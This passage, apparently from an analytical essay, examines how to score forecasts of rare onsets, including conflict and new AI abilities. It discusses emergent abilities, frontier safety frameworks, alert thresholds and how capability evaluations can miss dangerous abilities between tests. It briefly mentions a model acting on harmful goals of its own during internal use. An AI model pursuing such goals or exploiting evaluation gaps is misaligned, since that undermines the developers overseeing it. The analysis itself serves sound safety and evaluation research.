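Some scores for forecasts of whole distributions emphasise extreme outcomes and remain proper. One version of the CRPS adds up the squared errors only above a chosen level, but still includes every case, whether or not anything extreme happened. In the simulation above, this put the forecasters back in the right order, with 0.018 for the honest forecaster, 0.019 for the one who always gave the long-run distribution, and 0.575 for the exaggerator. However, in several of their simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at telling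 a good forecast from a slightly wrong one. They also found that the dilemma fades when outcomes are highly predictable, but outbreaks of war after a long peace are not that predictable.

### Choosing cases by what was known beforehand

Scoring only Mueller and Rauh's hard cases avoids the dilemma, even though it may seem to favour rare events, because their ten-year rule does not depend on what happened next. The chance of an onset in each remaining case is still q, so announcing q still gives the best expected Brier score. Selecting only cases where an onset occurred would change that chance to 1.

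Suppose 1,000 country-months meet the ten-year rule and two of them have an onset. One forecaster always gives the correct risk of 0.2%, and another always says 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.002 and 0.81 across all 1,000 cases, but 0.996 and 0.01 on the two onsets alone, where the second forecaster appears almost perfect.

The evaluation by Mittermaier and colleagues shows how the choice of cases can change a real ranking. Besides averaging the CRPS over all squares, they ranked their model and the five baselines within each country and year, then averaged the ranks. A rank of 1 is best:

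| Forecast | Average rank, all countries | Average rank, countries with deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| Mittermaier and colleagues' model | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| Zero deaths everywhere | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Counts from 12 past months, square and its neighbours | 2.32 | 2.83 |
| Counts from 12 past months, same square | 2.38 | 3.55 |
| Counts close to the last known one | 2.60 | 4.24 |
| Random counts from the past 240 months | 4.85 | 3.91 |

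The model ranks fifth of six across all countries but first when only countries with violence are counted. It always assigns a small probability to deaths, even in the calmest square, so in a country with no deaths it scores slightly worse than a perfect zero and ranks last. In each year, at least 39 of the 80 countries had no deaths.

The ranking restricted to countries with violence, which Mittermaier and colleagues prefer, arguing that predictions matter most there, depends on information nobody could have had at the start of the year. It also leaves out countries where a forecast of some risk was a false alarm. The bias is milder than in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, because a country with violence still contains many quiet squares and months in which false alarms count. The ranking over all countries treats a trivial loss in a peaceful country like a large one in a country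 at war. The model's small lead in average CRPS over all squares is better evidence for it than either ranking. To test for foresight of new violence, one could rank the forecasts in countries with no deaths in the years before the forecast, whether or not violence followed.

### Opposite verdicts from two proper scores

Even with a fair choice of cases, two proper scores can disagree about which forecasters are better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared forecasts by up to 30 language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The main test used computer-played rounds of Freeciv, a strategy game in which empires grow and sometimes collapse. Each model read a report on the state of a game and answered two kinds of question about its future. Some were yes/no questions, such as whether the Romans would have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60. For the matching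 numerical question, how much money they would have on turn 180, the model gave five points of a probability distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

Merrill and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each model's general capability, measured by an index of many benchmarks, and the quality of its forecasts. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.45 on the yes/no questions, scored by Brier score. On the numerical questions, scored by CRPS, it was +0.67 for the nearest turns but −0.42 for the most distant ones. The difference in question format doesn't explain this reversal. When they derived yes/no probabilities from the numerical forecasts for the four quantities that often fell during a game, more capable models again had better Brier scores (+0.50) but worse CRPS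 on the same quantities (−0.50).

The difference comes from the high end of the distributions. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance that a treasury will exceed 100 coins. One gives a 90% chance that it will end below 300 coins, and the other gives a 90% chance that it will end below 3,000. If the treasury ends at 150, both have a Brier score of 0.16. In the part of the CRPS that concerns the high end, the penalty is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 15 for the first forecaster and 285 for the second. More capable models detected growth better and raised their upper estimates further, which worsened their CRPS when the growth stopped.

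Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data. More capable models produced worse distributions when epidemics grew exponentially and then declined after an intervention (−0.62), but better ones when growth was linear before a similar drop (+0.61).

The real-world evidence is weaker. The correlation was also negative for COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers chose these series because they knew the rapid growth had ended, which biases the test against any forecaster who expects growth to continue. A fairer test used 1,339 measles seasons in US states before vaccination, not selected for dramatic reversals. At 20 weeks ahead, the correlation for the full distributions was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.03, while the Brier score showed no clear trend. However, the models received only unlabelled numbers, and someone who knows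 that a series shows an epidemic will expect it to peak. In a comparison of 23 models, telling them in one sentence that the data concerned a communicable disease moved the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.

Context did not always improve the forecasts. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

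## A test for forecasts of new AI abilities

Mueller and Rauh's way of choosing cases, by what was known on the forecast date, carries over to AI if tasks take the place of countries and a passing score takes the place of the first death. An onset test for forecasts of AI capabilities then has five steps:

1. For each question, fix the task, the threshold, the test conditions and the closing date in advance.
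2. Using only scores known on the forecast date, set aside every task on which a model has already passed the threshold. The remaining tasks are the at-risk set.
3. Sort the at-risk set by distance from the threshold. Tasks on which every model scores at chance are the hard cases.
4. Answer the same questions with a no-change forecast and with a trend extrapolation.
5. Compare all the forecasts by hit rate, precision, lead time and a proper score, both for the whole at-risk set and for each group within it.

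The at-risk set and the hard cases come from conflict research. The comparison with simple baselines comes from meteorology, where guides such as CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* list persistence as a standard reference forecast. The first step draws mainly on research into AI measurement.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, comes closest to proposing the same test. Howe tries to predict when an ability will appear during the training of a small model, and criticises earlier research on warning signs for never scoring them as forecasts. The method defines the event as the first crossing of a fixed threshold, gives no credit for an alarm that comes after the event, caps false alarms at 5%, and includes training runs in which the ability cannot form. But it doesn't sort cases by distance from the threshold or use a forecast of no change as a baseline. Its baselines are a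 rule based on training loss and a formula that gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. It also covers one training run at a time, whereas most public forecasts concern the best score that any model will reach by some date.

### Fixing the question

An AI model's score depends heavily on how researchers run the test. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several. If a forecasting question had set its threshold at 50%, this rise would have counted as an onset, although the model had not changed.

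A forecasting question can specify the scaffolding or allow any scaffolding that exists on the closing date. If it allows any, the forecaster also has to anticipate improvements in scaffolding. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* recommends that a forecast specify the exact model, benchmark version, scaffolding, tools, computing budget and grading method.

The benchmark version matters because a revision may change the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and has revised its set of tasks. For the seven models with results on both versions, the paper estimates that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Seven models are too few for a precise conversion, but a forecaster who carried a trend from one version to the other without adjusting it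 could get the date badly wrong.

Adding new questions to a benchmark can also change a model's score. When Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models on material from different years, both did better on questions about recent news than about older news, but worse at predicting citations in recent scientific papers than in older ones. A benchmark that keeps adding questions could therefore show an onset when the models have not changed, or hide a real one.

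Random variation can produce false onsets near a threshold. Suppose a model's true success rate is 48%, the threshold is 50% and the test has 100 questions. The model will reach the threshold by luck in about 38% of runs. If five equally good models each take the test once, there is about a 91% chance that at least one will pass. A simple safeguard is to count an ability only after two consecutive passes, as Howe does.

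The threshold should also be an absolute score. Howe at first defined the event as reaching half of a run's own maximum score, but an outlier late in one model's training distorted that maximum and therefore the date of the event.

### Choosing the cases and the baselines

The reason for setting aside the passed tasks is partly statistical. Political scientists who study the onset of war often code each year as one if a war began and zero if it did not. *Estimating Onsets of Binary Events in Panel Data* (Beiser-McGrath, 2015) points out that a zero can then mean either that a country was at peace or that it was already at war, and a statistical model treats the two cases as the same. Correcting this changed which variables appeared to be robust causes of civil war. Coding AI tasks this way would likewise give a zero this year both to a task that models passed last year and to one that they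 still fail.

The list of tasks needs to be fixed before the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions generated from news articles are biased towards things that happened. A list compiled from announcements of new AI abilities would have the same bias and would reward a forecaster who always expects a breakthrough, which is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. It is safer to take every task from a set of benchmarks chosen on the forecast date and to run the current models on all of them. Without these initial runs, an ability may look new only because no one had tested existing models for it.

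The best score's distance from the threshold replaces the number of years at peace. If a task has a threshold of 50% and the best score is 47%, an onset would not be surprising. The hard cases are tasks on which all models are still guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, a guessing model averages 25% and will usually score between about 17% and 33%, so scores in that range are not evidence of ability. On questions that require a written answer, a guessing model scores close to zero.

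The forecaster should also choose the trend extrapolation in advance, because several curves can fit the same scores but give different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) presents a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. The paper acknowledges that it judges its curves on the same data it uses to fit them, as METR did with its exponential trend, and calls for better ways to assess such forecasts.

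If a task's scores have been flat at chance, extending its own trend gives the same forecast as assuming no change, so a further baseline is needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty. With that scale, one can extend the trend in general capability and calculate the score it implies on the task. A forecaster who predicts an onset that this calculation also predicts has done better than the task's own trend, but no better than the general trend.

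The last part of the score is lead time, the time between the forecast and the ability's onset. For questions answered on 1 January, lead time is one month for an onset in February and eleven months for an onset in December. Howe insists on reporting lead time beside any measure of ranking skill, because a rule that detects an ability just as it appears can rank the cases perfectly and still give almost no warning.

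### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster answers 200 questions about whether the best AI model will be above a given threshold on some task a year from now. Models have already passed 120 of the thresholds, and they pass 12 of the other 80 during the year, so there are 12 onsets. The forecaster answers yes for the 120 and for 15 of the 80, including 8 of the onsets. A trend extrapolation gives a yes for 14 of the 80, including 7 of the onsets, all of which the forecaster also predicted.

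| | No change | Trend extrapolation | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all 200 questions | 94% | 94% | 94.5% |
| Right on the 80 at-risk questions | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| Hit rate | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Precision | no warnings | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Accuracy is nearly the same for all three, as in Finley's case. The hit rate and precision show that the forecaster did better than chance, since 15 flags placed at random among the 80 would have caught about two onsets. They also show that the forecaster added little to the trend.

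Probabilities give a finer comparison, but only with a suitable baseline. The answer is yes for 132 of the 200 questions, or 66%. A forecaster who says 66% every time has a Brier score of 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.224. Another forecaster knows only which thresholds models have already passed, and says 100% for those and 15% for the rest. This forecaster makes no error on the 120 questions about passed thresholds and has a Brier score of 0.1275 on the other 80, for an average of 0.051 over all 200. Relative to the constant 66% forecast, the skill score is 1 − 0.051 / 0.224, or 77%, even though this forecaster cannot distinguish between at-risk tasks.

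The remedy, as for the two islands of Hamill and Juras, is a baseline that uses each group's own base rate. (Averaging the two groups' skill scores would not work here, because the baseline's error on the passed tasks is zero and the formula would divide by it.)

Suppose the forecaster gives 53% to each flagged task and 6% to each of the other at-risk tasks. These are the shares that came true, so the example slightly overstates the forecaster's skill. The Brier score over all 200 questions is 0.037. Against the single base rate, the forecaster's skill score is 83%, hardly better than the 77% scored by the person who knew only the two groups. Against that person, it is 27%. Plain yes or no answers would have hidden even this much skill, because their Brier score on the at-risk tasks (0.1375) is worse than the score from saying 15% every time.

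Part of the 27% may again come from mixing unlike cases. Suppose the 80 tasks consist of 20 near the threshold, 30 further away and 30 at chance, with 8, 3 and 1 onsets. Someone who knew only these three rates would already improve on the 15% forecast. The forecaster's skill shrinks as the baseline gets better:

| Baseline | Brier score of the baseline | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all 200 tasks | 0.224 | 83% |
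| Separate rates for passed and at-risk tasks | 0.051 | 27% |
| Separate rates for passed tasks and three distances | 0.042 | 12% |
| Trend extrapolation, stated as probabilities | 0.041 | 8% |

The last row gives the extrapolation the same advantage as the forecaster by setting its probabilities equal to the shares that came true. If the forecaster's eight hits were seven tasks near the threshold and one further away, the hit rate on the hard cases is zero out of one, which no overall figure would show.

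The sample is also very small. With 8 hits out of 12, the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 90% for the hit rate and about 27% to 79% for precision, so beating the trend extrapolation by one hit is no evidence of better foresight. With 80 hits out of 120, the interval for the hit rate would narrow to roughly 58% to 75%.

### States, trends and breaks

A correct forecast about an AI ability can reflect three different achievements. Take a mathematics test with a threshold of 50%:

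- **Continuing a state.** The best score is already 60%, and the forecaster says that it will still be above 50% next year.
- **Continuing a trend across a threshold.** The best scores in the past three years were 20%, 30% and 40%, and the forecaster says that a model will pass 50% within two years.
- **Foreseeing a break in the trend.** The best score has stayed at 2% for three years, and the forecaster says that a model will soon pass. Correctly predicting that steady growth is about to stop also belongs here.

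Continuing a state deserves no credit as anticipation. Whether extending a trend does is less obvious.

In its favour, the forecast concerns something that has not happened, can turn out wrong and may leave years to prepare. Extending a regular pattern can produce a good prediction, as it does when astronomers predict eclipses. The step from 40% to 50% can also matter a great deal to a business or an attacker that needs a tool to work at least half the time. Forecasters also need judgement to decide which measure to follow, which curve to fit and whether the causes of past growth will last, and people with the same data often disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts trends in computing power and the empirical laws relating model size to performance among the inputs with real predictive value.

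One argument against it is that anyone can extend a line, and if enough people extend different ones, somebody will be right. The threshold may also be arbitrary. If a score rises ten points a year, moving the threshold from 50% to 60% delays the "new ability" by a year without any change in the models. Most importantly, extrapolating a trend cannot predict an ability whose scores have not begun to rise, or a change in the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a change in what drives the growth could make its forecast wrong.

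Extending a trend across a threshold is real anticipation, and often the most useful kind available. But it is weak evidence that a forecaster understands where new abilities come from, or will foresee the next one when the trend gives no sign of it. Evidence of that has to come from the tasks on which the forecaster and the trend extrapolation disagreed. In the worked example, the forecaster caught one of the five onsets that the extrapolation missed. Tasks that the extrapolation wrongly flagged also count, because a forecaster who left them unflagged correctly predicted that the trend would fall short.

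Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets one of its thresholds at a break in trend. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic considers AI research effectively automated if AI progress reaches double its expected rate and double the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency together normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow about 81-fold. A forecast that only extends the old trend cannot predict this event, because the event is a departure from that trend.

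### How far the comparison with conflict holds

The scoring works the same way for AI tasks as for countries, but the two differ in ways that affect how much a good score proves.

Conflict researchers can observe a country for hundreds of months, during which it may return to peace and have another onset, but AI abilities are rarely lost. Howe reports an exception in which a small public model learned to continue repeated patterns and then partly lost that ability late in training, with a key measure falling from 0.93 to 0.36. But if a question concerns the best score by any model so far, that score by definition cannot fall. Each task therefore supplies at most one onset and then leaves the at-risk set for good. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so researchers need to keep adding new tasks.

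Onsets in AI also come in batches. Wars sometimes spread across borders, but a single model release can push dozens of tasks past their thresholds at once. A forecaster who correctly guesses the release date will seem to have made dozens of separate correct predictions. Hamill and Juras mention a similar difficulty in meteorology, where errors at neighbouring points on a map are related and standard tests of independence are no longer valid.

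Suppose the 12 onsets in the example came from three releases, four in each, and that hits and misses within a release have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides 12 by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, so the 12 onsets count as about five independent ones. Three hits out of five would give a confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. A fair test of a forecaster therefore needs many releases as well as many tasks, and should report how many releases produced the hits.

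Conflict data cover nearly every country, but benchmark designers choose tasks because current models fail them and because success seems worth measuring. They have little reason to include tasks that models will obviously fail for decades. Onsets may therefore be much more common in benchmarks than among all the things AI cannot yet do, and a forecaster could score well just by assuming that models will soon pass new benchmarks. A good baseline would take the tasks in earlier benchmarks that models were about as far from passing, and use the share that they passed within a year.

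Finally, AI differs from war in that developers deliberately try to raise the published scores being forecast. Forecasters can fairly use knowledge of what developers are working on, much as Mueller and Rauh used newspapers. But a passing score may not show the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that benchmarks degrade as test questions leak into training data and developers optimise for the scores. Confirming each onset on similar questions that developers have never seen would help separate forecasts of new abilities from forecasts of successful test preparation.

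The logic of the at-risk set still applies despite these differences, but they make precise hit rates much harder to obtain for AI than for conflict. They also mean that a base rate from benchmarks can't be applied to AI abilities in general.

### What errors cost when safety depends on warnings

Some AI developers already rely on predictions of when new abilities will appear to keep their models safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies, most of which define dangerous capability thresholds and compare them with test results. Companies can't test continuously, so they need to know that a model is approaching a threshold before it gets there. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would test often enough to have warning before a model reached a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets lower "alert thresholds",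 meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

The gap between the alert and the danger is a safety margin. For it to work, this condition has to hold:

(danger threshold − alert threshold) / rate of progress ≥ time between tests + time to prepare safeguards

Suppose the alert threshold is a score of 40%, the danger threshold is 70% and scores rise by five points a month, so models take six months to get from one to the other. If the company tests every three months and needs three months to prepare, that is just enough time. If progress doubles to ten points a month, the gap lasts only three months. A model that passes the alert threshold just after one test could then reach the danger threshold by the next, leaving no time to prepare.

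The margin replaces the hard problem of foreseeing a dangerous ability with the easier one of extending a trend, but this works only if the trend holds. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it can fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that danger arrives between tests, or the dangerous ability may appear without any earlier warning sign, and then more frequent testing would not help. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they add that nobody can reliably predict how large the gap will be, or even whether there will be one. Forecasters could earn trust through a good record, but Barnett and Thiergart found no such records in 2024 and feared that there might be too few generations of models to build one before the dangerous abilities arrived.

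Google DeepMind's framework allows for faster progress: the company may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the margin no longer seems adequate. But it has to notice the acceleration first, and testing costs money. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated evaluation schedules using METR's data and found that, on a limited budget, the usual approach could be substantially late in detecting new risks. Anthropic publishes its main risk reports every three to six months and adds analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or uses one internally that poses significantly greater risks.

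European regulators may soon collect forecasts of this kind. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, one proposal would require developers to estimate when their future models may exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. Because each estimate would concern a tier that the developer's models had not yet reached, these estimates could eventually supply some of the track record that forecasts of new abilities lack.

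If a forecast misses the onset of a dangerous ability, a company may release the model without suitable safeguards or fail to protect it from theft. Testing before release can catch some of these misses, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that this may be too late for a model that acts on harmful goals of its own, since training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous.

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the company's response. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards were not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has made such delays depend partly on what its competitors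 are doing. Google DeepMind now responds to an alert with a closer assessment, and may raise the alert threshold if the model proves far from danger. That makes a false alarm less disruptive, but a higher threshold leaves a smaller margin next time, so one false alarm can contribute to a later miss.

These costs determine which simple forecast a forecaster has to beat. Briggs and Ruppert show that the best naive forecast depends on the loss from each kind of error as well as on the base rate. Suppose, in the worked example, that all 80 at-risk tasks measure dangerous abilities, that acting on a warning costs one unit and always prevents the harm, and that a missed onset costs L units. The total costs are:

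- No warnings: 12L
- The forecaster's 15 warnings: 15 + 4L
- Warnings for all 80 tasks: 80

Following the forecaster gives the smallest total loss if a miss is between about 2 and 16 times as bad as a warning. Below that range, never acting gives a smaller loss, and above it, preparing for all 80 abilities does. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a warning, following the forecaster gives a loss of 415 units, more than five times the loss from preparing for everything.

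## Sudden gains as language models grow

Scores on some of the hard cases stayed at chance through a series of increasingly large language models, then rose steeply in the next one. Researchers disagree about whether the smaller models' results gave any sign of the jump.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a single digit) in a text. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and they measure the amount of training by the number of arithmetic operations. Training minimises the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The loss falls very smoothly as models grow, but scores on downstream tasks such as arithmetic change less smoothly.

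### Abilities absent from smaller models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They add that simply extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted such an ability.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations, at which point their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations, about five times as many of each.

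Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, given one worked example, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. Anyone who accepted the explanation from GPT-3's developers would have expected a larger model of the same design to fail, although the developers had not made a dated forecast.

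Different models can gain the same ability at different sizes. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large scored close to chance. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. A forecast that ties an ability to a certain number of parameters can therefore go out of date even if it was right about the models of its time.

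The paper also names dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored no better than chance, and calls such tasks prime candidates for future emergence. This list resembles an at-risk set, but it gives no dates or probabilities. Researchers also picked the paper's examples of emergence after the scores had jumped, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often a flat score is followed by a jump.

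### Jumps created by the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a problem has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If errors in different digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

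| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A rise in p from 0.5 to 0.7 hardly changes the last column, but a rise from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts it from about 11% to 60%. Exact match gives credit only for a perfect answer, so it hides the early progress.

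By the same reasoning, a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in the score. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. So p equals e^(−loss), and the chance of getting ten tokens right is e^(−10 × loss). Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters. The exact-match score, plotted against model size on a logarithmic scale, then stays flat for a long stretch before rising steeply.

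A short test makes the flat stretch look even flatter. At p = 0.6, a model that answers 100 questions has about a 55% chance of getting none completely right, so a researcher could easily conclude that it has no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of digits one would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. However, four models are few for judging the shape of a curve, and none had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a range that includes the 13-billion-parameter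 model at which Wei and colleagues had found their jump in arithmetic.

The researchers also reviewed the abilities in BIG-Bench that earlier work had labelled emergent. Over 92% of them appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model rates the right option as the most probable and none otherwise. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of tasks use these two measures, because a widely used measure will account for many of the jumps whether or not it causes them.

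In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. The jumps disappeared. Suppose a question has two options and the probability a model gives the right one rises from 45% to 55%. The grade goes from 0 to 1, while the squared error falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

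Researchers could also create jumps on purpose. In small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

Some reported jumps may also be due to luck. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 measures and 10 model families, and a few of the many combinations will probably show a jump by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are products of measurement, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

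### Why a smooth score may not give the date

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that scoring by exact match can make gradual gains look sudden, and they found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were near chance. But they could not use that improvement to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

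In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies to the critics that for many tasks, people care about exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no help. A smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

To make such a prediction, a forecaster extends the smooth curve to a larger model and then converts the result into the useful score. Small errors in the extension can cause large errors in the predicted score. In the ten-digit example, p must be at least 0.933 for the score to reach a threshold of 50%. If a forecaster predicts a p of 0.95 and the new model reaches 0.90, the predicted score is 60% but the actual score is 35%, so the predicted onset does not occur. For an answer of 100 tokens, p would have to reach 0.993, which leaves even less room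 for error.

The conversion also depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model gets all ten digits right on 80% of questions and all ten wrong on the rest, its average p is 0.8 and its exact-match score is 80%. A model with the same average p but independent errors would score 11%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only an approximation, though it reproduced the general shape of the arithmetic results.

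Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a language model to an athlete who jumps a little higher each week and one day starts to clear a one-metre hurdle. The parts of an arithmetic answer are known, but the post points out that for many complex tasks, nobody may know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that researchers devised measures that show smooth progress only after they had found the sudden gains. It says that finding such a measure in advance would not be straightforward when testing, for example, whether a model helps people plan a biological attack.

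Some jumps remain even when the measure is smooth. Wei gives the example of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by training loss instead of size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

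Schaeffer and colleagues have a good explanation for many past jumps, but explaining a jump is easier than predicting when one will happen. Evidence on whether forecasts can do this has to come from attempts to fit curves to the scores of small models and predict the scores of larger ones.

### Identical training runs with different results

Most studies of emergence use a single trained model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models of the same size, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial parameter values and usually the order of its training data. On several tasks, the distribution of results had two separate peaks, one for runs that had gained the ability and one for runs that had not.

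| Task | Seeds per setting | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with training on sequences of up to 30 numbers and a test on 60 | 250 | Two peaks at many sizes; the failures disappeared in the largest networks |
| Addition, with training on up to 35 digits and a test on 40 | 200 | All failed at the smallest size; two peaks at many larger sizes |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | 80 (20 in some runs of the larger model) | Smaller model: near 0%, or 25% and above; larger model, on the same data: all around 25% or above |
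| Turning statements into questions | 80 | Six-layer networks: most at 100%, some at 0% |

The addition results show both sudden and gradual change. When Zhao and colleagues added layers to the network, the first successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy then rose gradually with further layers, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a larger size. Someone who trained only one network of each size would probably have concluded that addition becomes learnable at that larger size, although some smaller networks had already learned it.

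On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks grew wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but for a while fewer runs succeeded. A forecaster who extended the early decline would have wrongly predicted that average accuracy would keep falling.

In the question task, a network must learn to turn a statement into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a network that always moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules. Most of the six-layer networks in the table learned the correct rule, but some consistently moved the first auxiliary. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%.

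The evidence from MMLU is weaker. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layers to random values and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. The split in the table appeared when MMLU made up 10% of this mix. Since guessing gives 25%, a score near zero means the model failed to give valid answers. The two peaks therefore mostly separate runs that learned the answer format from runs that did not.

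Exact-match scoring does not explain the two peaks. On the addition task, Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously, and the results still formed two groups. On MMLU, the distribution of the loss also had more than one peak, while that of the ordinary training loss had only one. This goes against the idea that the jumps are purely a matter of scoring. Networks of the same size could either have an ability or lack it, which also goes against the idea that an ability appears at one fixed size.

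*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of variation in Pythia, a family of open language models. The study examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat a sequence, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive saved versions of the model, at a point in training that differed from run to run.

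Chance seems to matter less for broad averages. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of the same five sizes and found generally consistent accuracy on standard benchmarks, with only two outliers among the 50 runs. But an average over many questions can stay steady while particular skills vary, and different runs of the same model agreed only moderately on individual answers. On the hardest benchmarks, no model did better than guessing, so those tests could not have revealed a split between runs.

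All these experiments used small models, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Training a leading model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how much its abilities depend on the random seed.

### Chance in the onset test

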